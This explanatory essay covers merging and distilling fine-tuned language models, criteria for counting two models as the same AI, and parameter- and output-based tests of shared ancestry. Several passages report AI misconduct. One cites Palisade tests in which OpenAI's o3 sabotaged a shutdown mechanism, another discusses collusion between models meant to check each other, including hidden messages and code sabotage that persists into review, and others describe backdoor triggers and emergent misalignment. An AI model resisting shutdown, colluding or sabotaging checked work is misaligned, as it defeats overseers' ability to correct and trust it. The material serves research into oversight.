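*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained by on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used for the previous version. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) with seven, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) with five. The KAT-Coder developers chose distillation because merging parameters often produces a "see-saw effect", where one field improves and another gets worse. DeepSeek likewise wrote that distillation practically avoids the losses common in merging.

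Liang and colleagues' comparison is useful because developers have an interest in presenting their own recipe as the right one. They gave each trained method the same number of training steps and the same pool of questions. Plain on-policy distillation recovered only 30.0% of the specialists' gain, less than TIES did without any training. Fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers recovered 10.7%. DeepSeek used a similar method for V3.2, but on a much larger scale and with reinforcement learning afterwards.

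Liang and colleagues' own recipe recovered 97.0%. It first averages the parameters of the starting model and all six specialists, then distils from the specialists into this merged model, using questions that a specialist answers correctly and the starting model does not. A frozen copy of the merged model serves as an extra teacher to keep the student from drifting too far and forgetting what it already knew. This main stage recovered 91.3%, but only 71.4% when it began from the unmerged starting model and 60.8% without the frozen copy. A short second stage added the other 5.7 percentage points.

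The see-saw problem recurred in the second stage. General reasoning was still behind, so Liang and colleagues averaged its specialist into the student once more. General reasoning caught up, but the student moved away from the specialist in domain reasoning, another of the six fields. Its score there fell to 96.6% of the specialist's without further training from that specialist, but with that training the student ended at 98.9% or more in every field. The two stages took 585 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, not counting the training of the specialists.

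Chang and colleagues also found that merging and distillation work best together. Fifty steps of distillation raised their merged model's score from 67.6 to 69.8, which is 92% of the way from the base model's score to that of the best specialists. Distillation starting from the base model reached only 67.7 after 200 steps, about the same as the merged model's score before distillation. On spatial tasks for robots, the combined model scored 57.1 and the specialist 56.0, because some other specialists were better at parts of that field and the merge kept some of their ability.

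### The dispute over composability

These results bear on an argument on the forum LessWrong about whether fine-tunes are "composable", meaning that one can combine separately learned changes in a single model. The user devrandom claimed in *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that very capable future AIs made from one model would work together better than people do, partly because their weights would be identical, so "any fine-tune can be applied to all members".

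A commenter objected that fine-tuning on one task slightly damages performance on many others. The damage may be tolerable for a few tasks, but nobody could merge a million separately fine-tuned models into one of the same size and expect it to match each of them at its own task. In *All of devrandom's Comments + Replies*, devrandom replied that the main advantage is being able to send a fine-tune to all the copies at once, which is much faster than people can pass on what they know. The copies could also divide into groups of specialists.

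devrandom is right about a single fine-tune. If a thousand copies have the same parameters *θ*₀ and one of them learns *τ*, the others can add *τ* and become identical to it. They also take on whatever damage *τ* did to other skills. The difficulty begins when many copies learn different things at the same time.

Defenders of composability reply that large-scale training already combines updates from thousands of chips. Each chip holds a copy of the model and calculates a change to the parameters from its own batch of examples, and the software adds the changes together. If all the copies start from the same *θ*, the sum is exact, because the direction that most reduces the total error is the sum of the directions for the separate batches. But the software combines the chips' changes after every step or every few steps. Specialist models train for thousands of steps before their changes are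 added, and by then each has calculated its later steps from a different *θ*. The fall in merging accuracy between 256 and 2,048 steps is what one would expect if the sum becomes a worse approximation the longer the copies train separately.

Simple addition looks hopeless for the million models. With *λ* at one millionth, a change that only one model had made would shrink to a millionth of its size, and rounding to 16 bits would usually erase it. With *λ* = 1, a million unrelated task vectors of similar length would add up to a vector about √1,000,000 = 1,000 times as long as any one of them. If each model had moved by 15% of the length of *θ*₀, about as far as supervised fine-tuning takes them, the sum would be about 150 times as long as *θ*₀, and the base model's abilities would be lost. Methods such as TIES might do better than either, but Wang and colleagues tested at most 16 specialists.

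Sharing training data and outputs is more promising. Copies of a model could send the difficult cases they encounter to a central computer, which would train one model on all of them and send the new parameters back to every copy. This avoids having to add together changes made separately. Distillation from specialists is a version of this method. Liang and colleagues' 97% result suggests that one model can learn nearly everything that six specialists learned, though this takes another training run. DeepSeek and others have done it with ten or twelve specialists. It is still unknown whether a model of fixed size could learn a million specialities, since it may run out of capacity at some point.

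## By what criteria do two fine-tuned models count as the same AI?

A company that keeps its fine-tuned models separate, instead of distilling them into one, may want to know how many AIs it has. Suppose it has fine-tuned one base model into three, for radiology, tax and code. It sells the tax model under two names, one for accountants and one for the public. Each model has 1,000 running instances, and the tax instances are split 500 to each name. The tax instances share a memory, a store of notes that any of them can search and add to. The other instances share no memory.

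People who agree on all these facts can still arrive at very different totals:

| Criterion | What counts as one AI | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | everything made from one base | 1 |
| Parameters | each distinct set of parameters | 3 |
| Product | each name on sale | 4 |
| Memory | all instances that share a memory | 2,001 |
| Instance | each running instance | 3,000 |

By memory, the 1,000 radiology instances and the 1,000 code instances each count separately, and the 1,000 tax instances count as one. If the two tax products kept separate notes, the total would be 2,002. (The base is a further set of parameters, but nobody is running it, so the table leaves it out.)

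Several of these criteria come from Vivek Hebbar's *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"*, published in June 2024 on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site. The post is mainly about collusion, where AIs that are supposed to check each other work together instead. Hebbar therefore compares actions, which can be as small as a single word of output, and lists senses in which two actions can come from the same AI.

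### Parameters, ancestry and behaviour

Two models are the same by parameter identity only if all their parameters are equal. Anyone who has both files can check this by comparing the parameters. This is the right criterion for reusing test results. If a hospital has tested the radiology model on 5,000 reports, the results also apply to any other copy with the same parameters and surrounding software. The two tax products are one model by this criterion.

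Requiring identical parameters is misleading when a difference in parameters doesn't change the output, as when two networks differ only in the order of their units or when merging an adapter has rounded a few parameters. Identical parameters also don't guarantee identical behaviour in use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters, but Anthropic's filters make them very different products for cybersecurity.

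Two models are the same by pretrain identity if they come from one pretraining run, as the radiology, tax and code models do. Hebbar gives reasons this matters for safety. Models with a shared training history are more likely to have the same hidden problems, such as scheming (secretly pursuing goals that their developers don't want) or the effects of poisoned training data. If they have similar bad goals, they may be more inclined to cooperate. Similar internal concepts could also make it easier for them to hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. Outsiders can't always see a developer's records, so they may need statistical tests to show that two models share a pretraining run.

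Models from one pretraining run can behave very differently. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe an experiment in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. The resulting model gave anti-human, violent or deceptive answers to 50% of the evaluation questions, most of which had nothing to do with code. A control model, fine-tuned on secure code, gave none. The two are the same AI by pretrain identity, but a hospital choosing a model would not treat them as interchangeable. Pretrain identity also groups early and late checkpoints from one run together as one AI, although Shiromani found that a stretch of pretraining can move the parameters more than twice as far as supervised fine-tuning does.

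Models from separate pretraining runs may also be less independent than they look. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports a hypothesis from a team at MIT that very different models, including language and image models, are converging on a shared representation of the world behind their data. If so, two models with no common ancestor could still have much in common, though similar representations need not lead to the same mistakes.

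A third approach compares what the models do and ignores how developers made them. Two models are the same if their behaviour differs by no more than a stated tolerance on a stated set of inputs. One simple measure is *d*(A, B), the share of test questions to which models A and B give different answers. This approach suits a customer who wants to replace one model with another without disrupting anything else. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) summarises a related philosophical criterion from Ferrario. It treats AI systems of the same kind as identical if they have equal "trustworthiness profiles" (sets of operational commitments), whatever their physical make-up.

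The result depends heavily on the questions. The radiology and tax models might agree on 99% of general-knowledge questions but on very few about tax deductions. A test can also miss rare behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin note that developers can fine-tune a model so that particular trigger words switch it to malicious behaviour. Such a model could match a harmless one on every question in a test that leaves out those words.

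### Context, activations and memory

Instances of the same model can have more or less in common while they run. A language model processes its context from left to right, and for each word it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, that depend only on that word and the words before it. The server stores some of these activations for the model to use for every later word. Two outputs share context if the same text was in both inputs, and they share activations if the same model produced both from contexts that begin with the same text.

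Hebbar's example shows why the difference matters. A model reads a request, writes some Python code, and then reads a further instruction to check the code for security flaws. Suppose the activations on the original request contain a signal to sabotage the work. The model can use that signal both when it writes the code and when it reviews it. If the developer instead puts the reviewing instruction at the start of a fresh context, all the activations after it will be different. The reviewer reads the same request and the same code, but no longer has access to the stored signal. (The same parameters might compute a similar signal again from the same request, so this is a weaker safeguard than it may seem.)

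Activations can carry a lot of information that is not in the text. According to Beckmann and Butlin, when Llama 3 70B computes a word after 100 earlier ones, it can draw on 64,000 stored signals of 128 numbers each. Each earlier position has one signal for each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers. They also tested whether these signals affect how a model describes itself. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant had gradually come to claim that it was conscious. In one condition, they changed some of the stored activations for its earlier replies by about 15%, but kept the text and the model's parameters the same. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a "language model" every time with the changed ones. Beckmann and Butlin describe the experiment as preliminary, and it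 covers only one model.

Shared activations are a poor basis for counting AIs unless someone specifies which activations matter. If each of the company's four products opens every conversation with its own standing instructions, all the instances of a product share activations for those instructions, and the count is four. If we ignore those instructions and the conversations have nothing else in common, the count goes back to 3,000.

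Instances that have no activations in common can still share a memory. Hebbar suggests that we might sometimes treat all the instances with access to one memory as a single AI, because they have a common base of knowledge and are better able to make shared plans. Memory matters most when the parameters no longer change, since it may then be the only place where an AI's knowledge and plans can develop. If one tax instance records a higher tax allowance, the other 999 can use the new figure the same day, but a wrong figure can also reach all of them without affecting the code model.

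But sharing a memory can be a very loose connection. A hospital might let its radiology model and another company's model read and write the same patient records. The memory criterion would count them as one AI, although they have different parameters, makers and purposes. We would not say that two doctors are one person just because they use the same records.

### Reward, role and "revealed identity"

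Other criteria come from how developers trained the models. In reinforcement learning, two actions share a reward if the training software uses the same score to adjust both. Hebbar imagines one model playing a game as three players, red, blue and green. The software adjusts each player's moves using that player's score. This trains red's moves to work together to raise red's score, but not to help green, so the players count as three AIs by the reward criterion. They count as one AI by the criterion of shared activations, because all three share the model's activations and, unless the developers prevent it, training on green's score also adjusts calculations from earlier red turns.

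Different models can also share a reward. The company in the example could train its tax and code models together on payroll software, and reward both when the finished program calculates the right tax. This would encourage the two models to cooperate even though they have different parameters, so one might not be an independent check on the other's work. But this criterion doesn't apply to a model that has only had supervised fine-tuning, and it can't be used to count the 3,000 instances in the example, because they are answering customers and not receiving rewards.

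Two kinds of input share a role in training if the developer trained the model on both in the same way. Suppose the company trained its code model to write programs, with automatic tests as the reward, and to criticise programs, with human ratings as the reward. The model may then behave differently enough as a writer and as a critic for us to treat it as two agents, though only if it can distinguish the two kinds of input. By this criterion the example contains four AIs (radiology, tax, code writing and code criticism), which are not the same four as the products. Hebbar is unsure how important this sense of sameness is.

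A reader of Hebbar's post pointed out that all these criteria are facts about the set-up, and proposed another called "revealed identity", which is whether an AI treats another as itself and cooperates with it accordingly. There is a little evidence that some models do. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When Palisade added to the prompt that the computer held the only copy of the model, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. The evidence is indirect, because the added sentence could also have increased resistance by making self-preservation more prominent in the prompt.

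Revealed identity may also be easy to change. According to *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026), telling a model to identify with, for example, its weights or a single conversation can alter its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. A count of AIs based on revealed identity could therefore change with one line of a prompt.

### When sameness does not carry over

To count AIs, we need to sort models into groups so that each model belongs to exactly one group. This works only if the criterion for sameness is transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Equality of parameters is transitive, but similarity within a tolerance is not, because A and C can differ by more than the tolerance even if B is within the tolerance of both.

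Suppose the radiology and tax models give different answers to 4% of test questions, the tax and code models also differ on 4%, and the radiology and code models differ on 7%. With a tolerance of 5%, the tax model counts as the same AI as each of the other two, but the radiology and code models count as different AIs, so the three models can't be consistently counted as one, two or three AIs. A tolerance of 3% would give three AIs, and a tolerance of 7% would give one.

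The general rule is

*d*(A, C) ≤ *d*(A, B) + *d*(B, C)

because A and C can only answer a question differently if B differs from at least one of them. With a tolerance *ε*, two models at the ends of a chain of *n* permitted steps may therefore be as much as *nε* apart. If the company updates its tax model every week, and each update changes the answers to a random 1% of questions, the chance that an answer stays the same through 50 updates is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. About 39% of the answers will have changed at least once within a year. Every version was well within tolerance of the one before it, but the latest version is a long way from the first. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the ship in the old puzzle whose owners replace it plank by plank.

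Treating any two models as the same AI if a chain of small steps connects them would make the rule transitive, but it would also make the first and last versions of the tax model the same AI. If the chain could include models that nobody has built, nearly all models with the same layout would count as one AI, because we could follow a straight line through their weights from one model to another, in steps small enough to change the word probabilities as little as we like.

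A more practical solution is to compare every version with a fixed reference, such as the version a hospital approved. This would catch the gradual drift and show whether a version is close enough to the approved one. But it wouldn't determine how many AIs the versions count as, and two versions that each differ from the reference on 5% of questions may differ from each other on 10%.

Common ancestry is transitive as long as no model has more than one parent, meaning a model whose parameters were its starting point. Lineages then form trees, each with a pretrained model at the root. Every model belongs to exactly one tree, so we can sort models by root without overlap.

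If a model can have two parents, sharing an ancestor no longer sorts models into separate groups. Suppose the company fine-tunes a new model from its own base on answers from a competitor's model, and we count the competitor's model as a parent. The new model then shares an ancestor with the radiology model and with the competitor's model, but those two share none with each other. In the same way, you are related by blood to your mother's sister and your father's brother, who usually aren't related to each other.

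If we traced a model's ancestry only through its starting parameters and ignored its teachers, a distilled model would count as unrelated to the model it imitates. The ancestry still wouldn't always form a tree with a single root, because an average of two separately pretrained networks would have two.

Merging models within a family causes fewer problems. If the company merges its radiology and tax models, the result still has only one pretrained ancestor, so pretrain identity holds. But the family no longer divides neatly into a radiology branch and a tax branch, because the merged model belongs to both.

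Shared memory can fail as a criterion in the same way. If one code instance has access to both the tax notes and a separate set of project notes, it shares memory with two groups that share none with each other. Anyone who counts AIs by memory then has to decide whether that instance makes the two groups one AI.

### Trees, characters and minds

Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, thinks that individuality in AI is often closer to that of plants such as aspens and grafted apple trees than to that of humans. Pando is an aspen grove in Utah with around 47,000 genetically identical trees on one root system. For some purposes each tree counts as an individual, because the others stay standing if you cut it down, but for other purposes the whole grove counts as one, because the trees share their genes and roots. Apple growers graft a branch of one variety onto the trunk of another, producing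 a single tree with two sets of genes.

Kulveit divides a language model's psychology into a surface layer of almost automatic responses, a character layer with a fairly stable personality, and a "predictive ground", the underlying machinery for predicting text. One ground can support many characters, so the same weights could support both the polite assistant Claude and a sneaky character he calls "Fraud". One character can probably also have several grounds, because a developer with enough data could fine-tune a different model to reproduce it fairly well. If the company in the example moved its tax assistant to a new base model and trained it to have the same manner, customers might consider it the same assistant, although by pretrain identity it would be a new one.

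Kulveit argues that assuming AIs are individuals like humans may lead people to expect too much consistency from one AI and to underestimate how well several similar AIs could cooperate. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and trying to make your hands fight, which is hard to do for real because one brain controls both. This comparison exaggerates the risk of cooperation in many schemes where AIs check each other. Unlike your hands, two instances of a model usually have separate activations and may have no information about each other's plans.

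Loi separates recognising a character from identifying an individual. A listener can recognise David Gilmour's style in a guitar solo without knowing who is playing, and a reader can recognise a response as typical of Claude even when a person or another model wrote it. Different models can have the same character, and one model can lose its character during a long conversation. Loi acknowledges that no one has yet tested whether people can recognise Claude without its name and stock phrases. But the distinction helps explain the protests when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o. Some users missed its warmth, and for them a replacement with the same character might have mattered more than one with the same parameters.

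A harder question is what, if anything, in these systems is a mind. David Chalmers rejects the model itself because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. He favours the "thread", a conversation that can continue even when software switches it from one model to another. Beckmann and Butlin, who survey the candidates, prefer the "virtual instance", one model's part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. If software transfers a conversation from the radiology model to the tax model, Chalmers would count one individual and Beckmann and Butlin would count two.

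Their argument relies on activations. Researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and found a representation of "rabbit" in its activations before it began the new line. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would get those two words but not the stored activations. It would have to compute its own from the text, and might end the line with "habit". Moving a conversation to another server is different, because the same model can recompute nearly the same activations. Birch rejects all these candidates. He thinks the connections between one step of the calculation and the next are too weak to form any lasting individual. However, he mainly considered the transcript and the similarity of the weights, and Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooked the activations.

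They also propose two ways of counting by persona, a stable set of values and traits that a model can adopt. Suppose all 3,000 conversations in the example begin with an ordinary assistant persona, and ten of the tax conversations drift into the persona that claims to be conscious. If a mind is a stretch of one conversation with one persona, there are 3,010 minds. If a mind is one model's persona across all of that model's conversations, there are four: the three assistants and the tax model's other persona. Both counts require personas to have reasonably clear boundaries, and the evidence that they do is still limited.

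### One correct criterion, or one for each purpose?

*One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) uses a puzzle to test whether any one criterion can be correct. The question matters, according to the subtitle, because "if you can't count agents, you don't know what they are." In the puzzle, you have an assistant called Spot, which runs on a model called Fission 4.3. You copy it for your sister, with its personality and some of its memories, and she calls the copy Spotty. Later you move Spot to Fission 4.4, which makes it too friendly, so you add a prompt written by another user to restore its old manner. Your sister stays on 4.3 and makes Spotty less agreeable. Two agents now remember you, thousands run on Spot's model, and hundreds of those also have its added prompt.

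If we go by parameters, the old Spot is the same AI as Spotty and a different one from today's Spot. If we go by memory, today's Spot has the better claim to be your assistant. If we go by character, hundreds of other people's assistants might be nearly as close. Someone who thinks one criterion is correct has to say which of these answers is wrong, and why.

The best argument for a single correct criterion concerns minds. If some AIs can suffer, it matters how many of them do, and we can't settle that by choosing a convenient count, just as the number of puppies in a sack doesn't depend on why we want to know it. This argument supports one correct count of minds, if there are any, but it doesn't show that a hospital must use the same count to decide when to repeat its safety tests. Even for minds, Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may turn out to be no single clearly correct solution,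 and that a language model might host minds of more than one kind. They also cite Jones and colleagues, who argue that we can count language models at different levels in different contexts.

The wrong count also matters for assigning responsibility for harm. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which separates AIs from one another by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If each is content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one won't deter either, so the law must treat them as a single agent. Only the twins' goals differ between the two cases, not their bodies or genes.

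By this criterion, seventeen copies of a model working on one task could be one agent or seventeen, depending on whether they pursue the same goals. Arbel and colleagues admit that shared goals are hard to observe, because instances can behave alike with different goals or differently with the same goal. To get around this, they propose a legal entity, owned by people and run by AIs, that would hold property and pay for harm. They predict that the future AIs in charge would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because otherwise they might lose the entity's money, but nobody has tested this at scale.

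The argument for letting the purpose decide is that an AI's parameters, memories, character and goals can vary independently, so a count that is useful for one purpose can be useless for another. A person's body, mind and motivation ordinarily go together, so one count serves for taxes, friendships and prison sentences. Kulveit points out that nobody who reads about a climber reaching the summit of Everest asks whether his body, his mind or his motivation got there. For AIs, *The Artificial Self* describes six possible boundaries, from the weights to a whole line of successive models, and argues that several different choices of boundary can each be consistent.

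The purpose of counting determines the criterion, and the facts then determine the count, so a company can't choose whichever count suits it. It can't call the radiology and tax models "one AI" just because it wants to reuse a safety test, or "two AIs" just because one of them causes harm. A common base is not enough for reusing the test, which requires the two models to have equal parameters, or at least sufficiently similar behaviour on the inputs that matter.

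This only works if people state their purpose. A forecasting question that requires a "unified system", for example, may leave open whether three models fine-tuned from one base model qualify. More information about the models won't settle that unless the question's writers say which kind of unity they meant.

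## Can tests show that two models come from the same pretrained model?

Developers don't always disclose which pretrained model they started from, so a hospital that wants a second model with no ancestor in common with its first may have to work this out from the models themselves. Any fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so comparing files for an exact match doesn't help. If both sets of parameters are public, an investigator can look for patterns in them that survive further training. If a company only lets people send questions to its model, the investigator has to compare answers instead.

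### Comparing parameters

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe a test that needs only the two files of parameters. It relies on the way a language model's layers work. Each layer takes in a list of *d* numbers, calculates corrections to it, and adds them to the list. For one of these corrections, the layer multiplies the list by a matrix *U*, which gives a longer list, applies a simple function to each number, and then multiplies by another matrix *V*, which brings the list back to *d* numbers. The test ignores the simple function and multiplies the two matrices together:

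*M* = *VU*

Shuffling the units in the longer list is an easy way to disguise a copied model, but it doesn't affect a test that uses the product, because *M* stays the same.

In trained models, the entries on the diagonal of *M*, which connect each number in the list to itself, tend to be large and similar to one another. Independently trained models have this feature too, so it would make strangers look related. The test removes it by subtracting the average of the diagonal entries from each of them:

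*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *M*, and *I* is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose one model's *M* has the rows (−3, 1) and (2, −5), and another's has the rows (−4, −2) and (1, −4). Both diagonals average −4, so subtracting −4*I* leaves the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1) for the first model and (0, −2) and (1, 0) for the second. The cosine, the usual measure of similarity between lists of numbers, is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. For the entries of these two matrices, it is 0.84 before the subtraction and 0 after it.

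The test calculates the cosine between the remainders for every pair of layers, finds the best matching of one model's layers with the other's, and averages the cosines of the matched layers. Two models count as related if their score is higher than every score between the reference model and models known to be independent.

Thakur and Khoury measure how well the test works by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The test reached 1.0 on 52 pairs of very small networks and on 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million parameters. Among the language models, fine-tuned copies scored 0.980 on average against their base, and copies with a merged adapter scored 0.998. Independently trained models averaged 0.003. Distilled students, which started from fresh parameters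 and learned to imitate the base, averaged 0.002.

Plain cosine similarity between the two models' parameters also reached 1.0 on both sets of pairs, so the extra steps help only if someone has disguised the copy. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled and rescaled the hidden units of the very small networks, plain cosine similarity fell to 0.80, while their method stayed at 1.0.

They also tried the test on real models with the same layout as Meta's Llama-2-7B. Two documented descendants, the chat version and Vicuna, scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which was built from Llama 2 with much more pretraining, scored only 0.336. Seven independently trained models scored close to zero. When *n* independent models are used to set the threshold, the method guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1 in 8 for seven models. The real rate is probably much lower, since even CodeLlama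 scored far above the independent models, but seven models are too few to show that.

The score is the same whichever model comes first, so it can't show which of the two is the ancestor. Thakur and Khoury also warn that it doesn't establish ownership. The test requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same *d*. A determined copier can also remove the evidence by training the copy further. In an experiment on very small networks, bringing a copy's score down to the threshold reduced its performance by 1.5%, and bringing the score reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

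### Comparing answers

Two good models will often give the same correct answers even if they are unrelated, so shared unusual mistakes are better evidence that they come from the same pretrained model. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use this idea for a test in *Stemma*. The test is named after the method scholars use to work out how old texts descend from one another, based on the variants the texts have inherited.

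The investigator needs the source model's probabilities, but only text from the suspect model. The source model answers 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public set of exam-style questions, several times each, with the options reordered each time. The software keeps a question only if the source model chooses the same wrong option in nearly every order and gives it a clearly higher probability than any other option. It also gives priority to questions where an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. The best 40 questions become the source model's fingerprint. The suspect model then answers those 40 in every order, and its score is the share of its answers that match the source model's.

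The version of Qwen-2.5-7B that Alibaba fine-tuned to follow instructions matched the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, a different model from the same company, matched it on 10. With 40 questions chosen at random, the figures were 32 and 21.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models and obtained an AUROC of 0.967. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, their test identified 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%) and wrongly flagged six or seven of the 672 unrelated pairs. None of the four earlier output tests they tried identified more than 19.4% of related pairs at the same false-alarm rate.

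Much of that gap came from prompt formats. The base models' fingerprints came from plain text, while many of the suspect models received questions in a chat format, which made the earlier tests less accurate. When every model received plain text, one of the earlier tests had a higher AUROC than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965), though Stemma still identified more related pairs at the 1% threshold.

Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high when few of the tested models descend from the source. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from it. The test would correctly flag about 88 of those and wrongly flag about 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the flagged models would not be descendants. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should make an accusation based on the test alone.

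The same problem arises when there is one suspect and many possible ancestors. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the chances are independent, comparing a model with 50 unrelated candidates produces at least one false alarm about 39% of the time. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore test all the candidates together. Their software gives every model the same prompts, up to 100,000 unfinished sentences, and measures how much each candidate's responses differ from the suspect's. It then shuffles these differences among the candidates many times to see how close the closest candidate would be by chance. If the actual closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, the software adds it to the list of ancestors, removes it from the pool, and repeats the test until no candidate stands out.

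The benchmark uses 455 public models with up to 3 billion parameters. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the software listed both in 96% of trials, and its lists averaged 2.1 models. The method is designed to miss a true ancestor in at most 5% of cases. It can still wrongly list a model as an ancestor, especially in large pools, which are more likely to contain a relative of the true ancestor that behaves much like it.

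The result of any test that feeds text to the models also depends on who chooses the text. *SELF* (2025) reports that two earlier fingerprinting methods, REEF and HuRef, can make unrelated models look related. Picking a convenient dataset was enough to do this with REEF, while specially constructed inputs made Qwen1.5-7B look very similar to Llama2-7B under HuRef. Stemma's questions are less open to such manipulation because software selects them by fixed rules before the suspect model answers, but an accused company would still have reason to ask for a second set.

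### Likeness without shared ancestry

Thakur and Khoury count a distilled model trained from fresh parameters as unrelated to its teacher, while Zhang and colleagues count distillation as one way to make a related model. Both choices are reasonable, so a parameter test and an output test can give opposite results for the same pair of models without either being faulty.

Training data can also make models alike. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared 32 models from nine families. They gave each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and recorded the 20 words or pieces of words that it ranked highest near the end of its calculation. For each sentence, they divided the number of words that two models' lists shared by the number of different words on the two lists combined. They then averaged the results over all the sentences to get the similarity of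 the two models. Two lists of 20 with 10 words in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

Some words, such as "the", appear on many lists whatever the sentence is. Wu and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing one model's list for one sentence with another model's list for a different sentence, and subtracted it to get a corrected score:

| Relationship | Pairs | Similarity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
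| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Base and a model fine-tuned from it | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The models trained separately on identical data share no parameters, yet they were more similar to each other than the fine-tuned models were to their own bases. A high similarity score therefore does not prove that two models come from the same base.

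The top two rows contain only three pairs each, though, and the correction nearly closes the gap between them. The fine-tuned models in the table are also unusual, because DeepSeek made them by training Qwen and Llama models to imitate its own reasoning model, R1. More ordinary fine-tuning preserves much more of the base. The base and instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-7B had a similarity of 0.76, and those of Qwen2.5-32B had 0.81, both far above anything that shared data produced.

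The three pairs trained on identical data all come from one family, Pythia, so they also share a developer and a training recipe. Wu and colleagues therefore compared Pythia with models that other groups had trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. One, RWKV, has a different kind of network and could not have inherited Pythia's parameters. Its corrected similarity to Pythia, measured on the models' final outputs, was 0.43, the same as between Pythia models. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

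Output tests are better at finding a group of similar models than at identifying the base model. When Wu and colleagues searched 33 candidates for the bases of five models trained to imitate R1, the right base was always in the top two but came first only once. The closest match to the 14-billion-parameter imitator was the 32-billion-parameter one, which has a different base but the same teacher.

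Models with the same base and the same fine-tuning data can still be distinguishable. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) fine-tuned one pretrained model three times on the same instruction data, changing only the order of the examples. They trained classifiers to guess which of the three models had written a given text. A classifier that only counted words was right 39.9% of the time and a neural network 40.3%, compared with 33.3% by chance. The signal in a single text is weak, but someone with thousands of texts from one model could combine these signals to identify it with much more confidence.

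Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models that had learned from the same pretraining data but started from different random numbers. When the fine-tuning data came in the same order, the neural network was right 40.8% of the time, so models from three bases were hardly easier to tell apart than models from one. Differences in pretraining data have a much larger effect. For six public model families, the neural network was right 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. Being able to tell two models apart is no evidence that they have different bases, and a strong likeness doesn't prove that they share one.

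### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A public dispute in 2025 shows how hard it can be to settle a real case. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, as open source on 30 June. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper claiming that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen-2.5 14B, a model from its competitor Alibaba. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), proposed that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, which means converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

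The test uses the four attention matrices in each layer. It calculates the standard deviation of each matrix's entries, which measures how widely they are spread. This gives four curves per model, each with one point per layer. The correlation between two models' curves measures how closely their shapes match, with 1 being a perfect match. For Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models tested scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

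Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab added that Pangu Pro MoE was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

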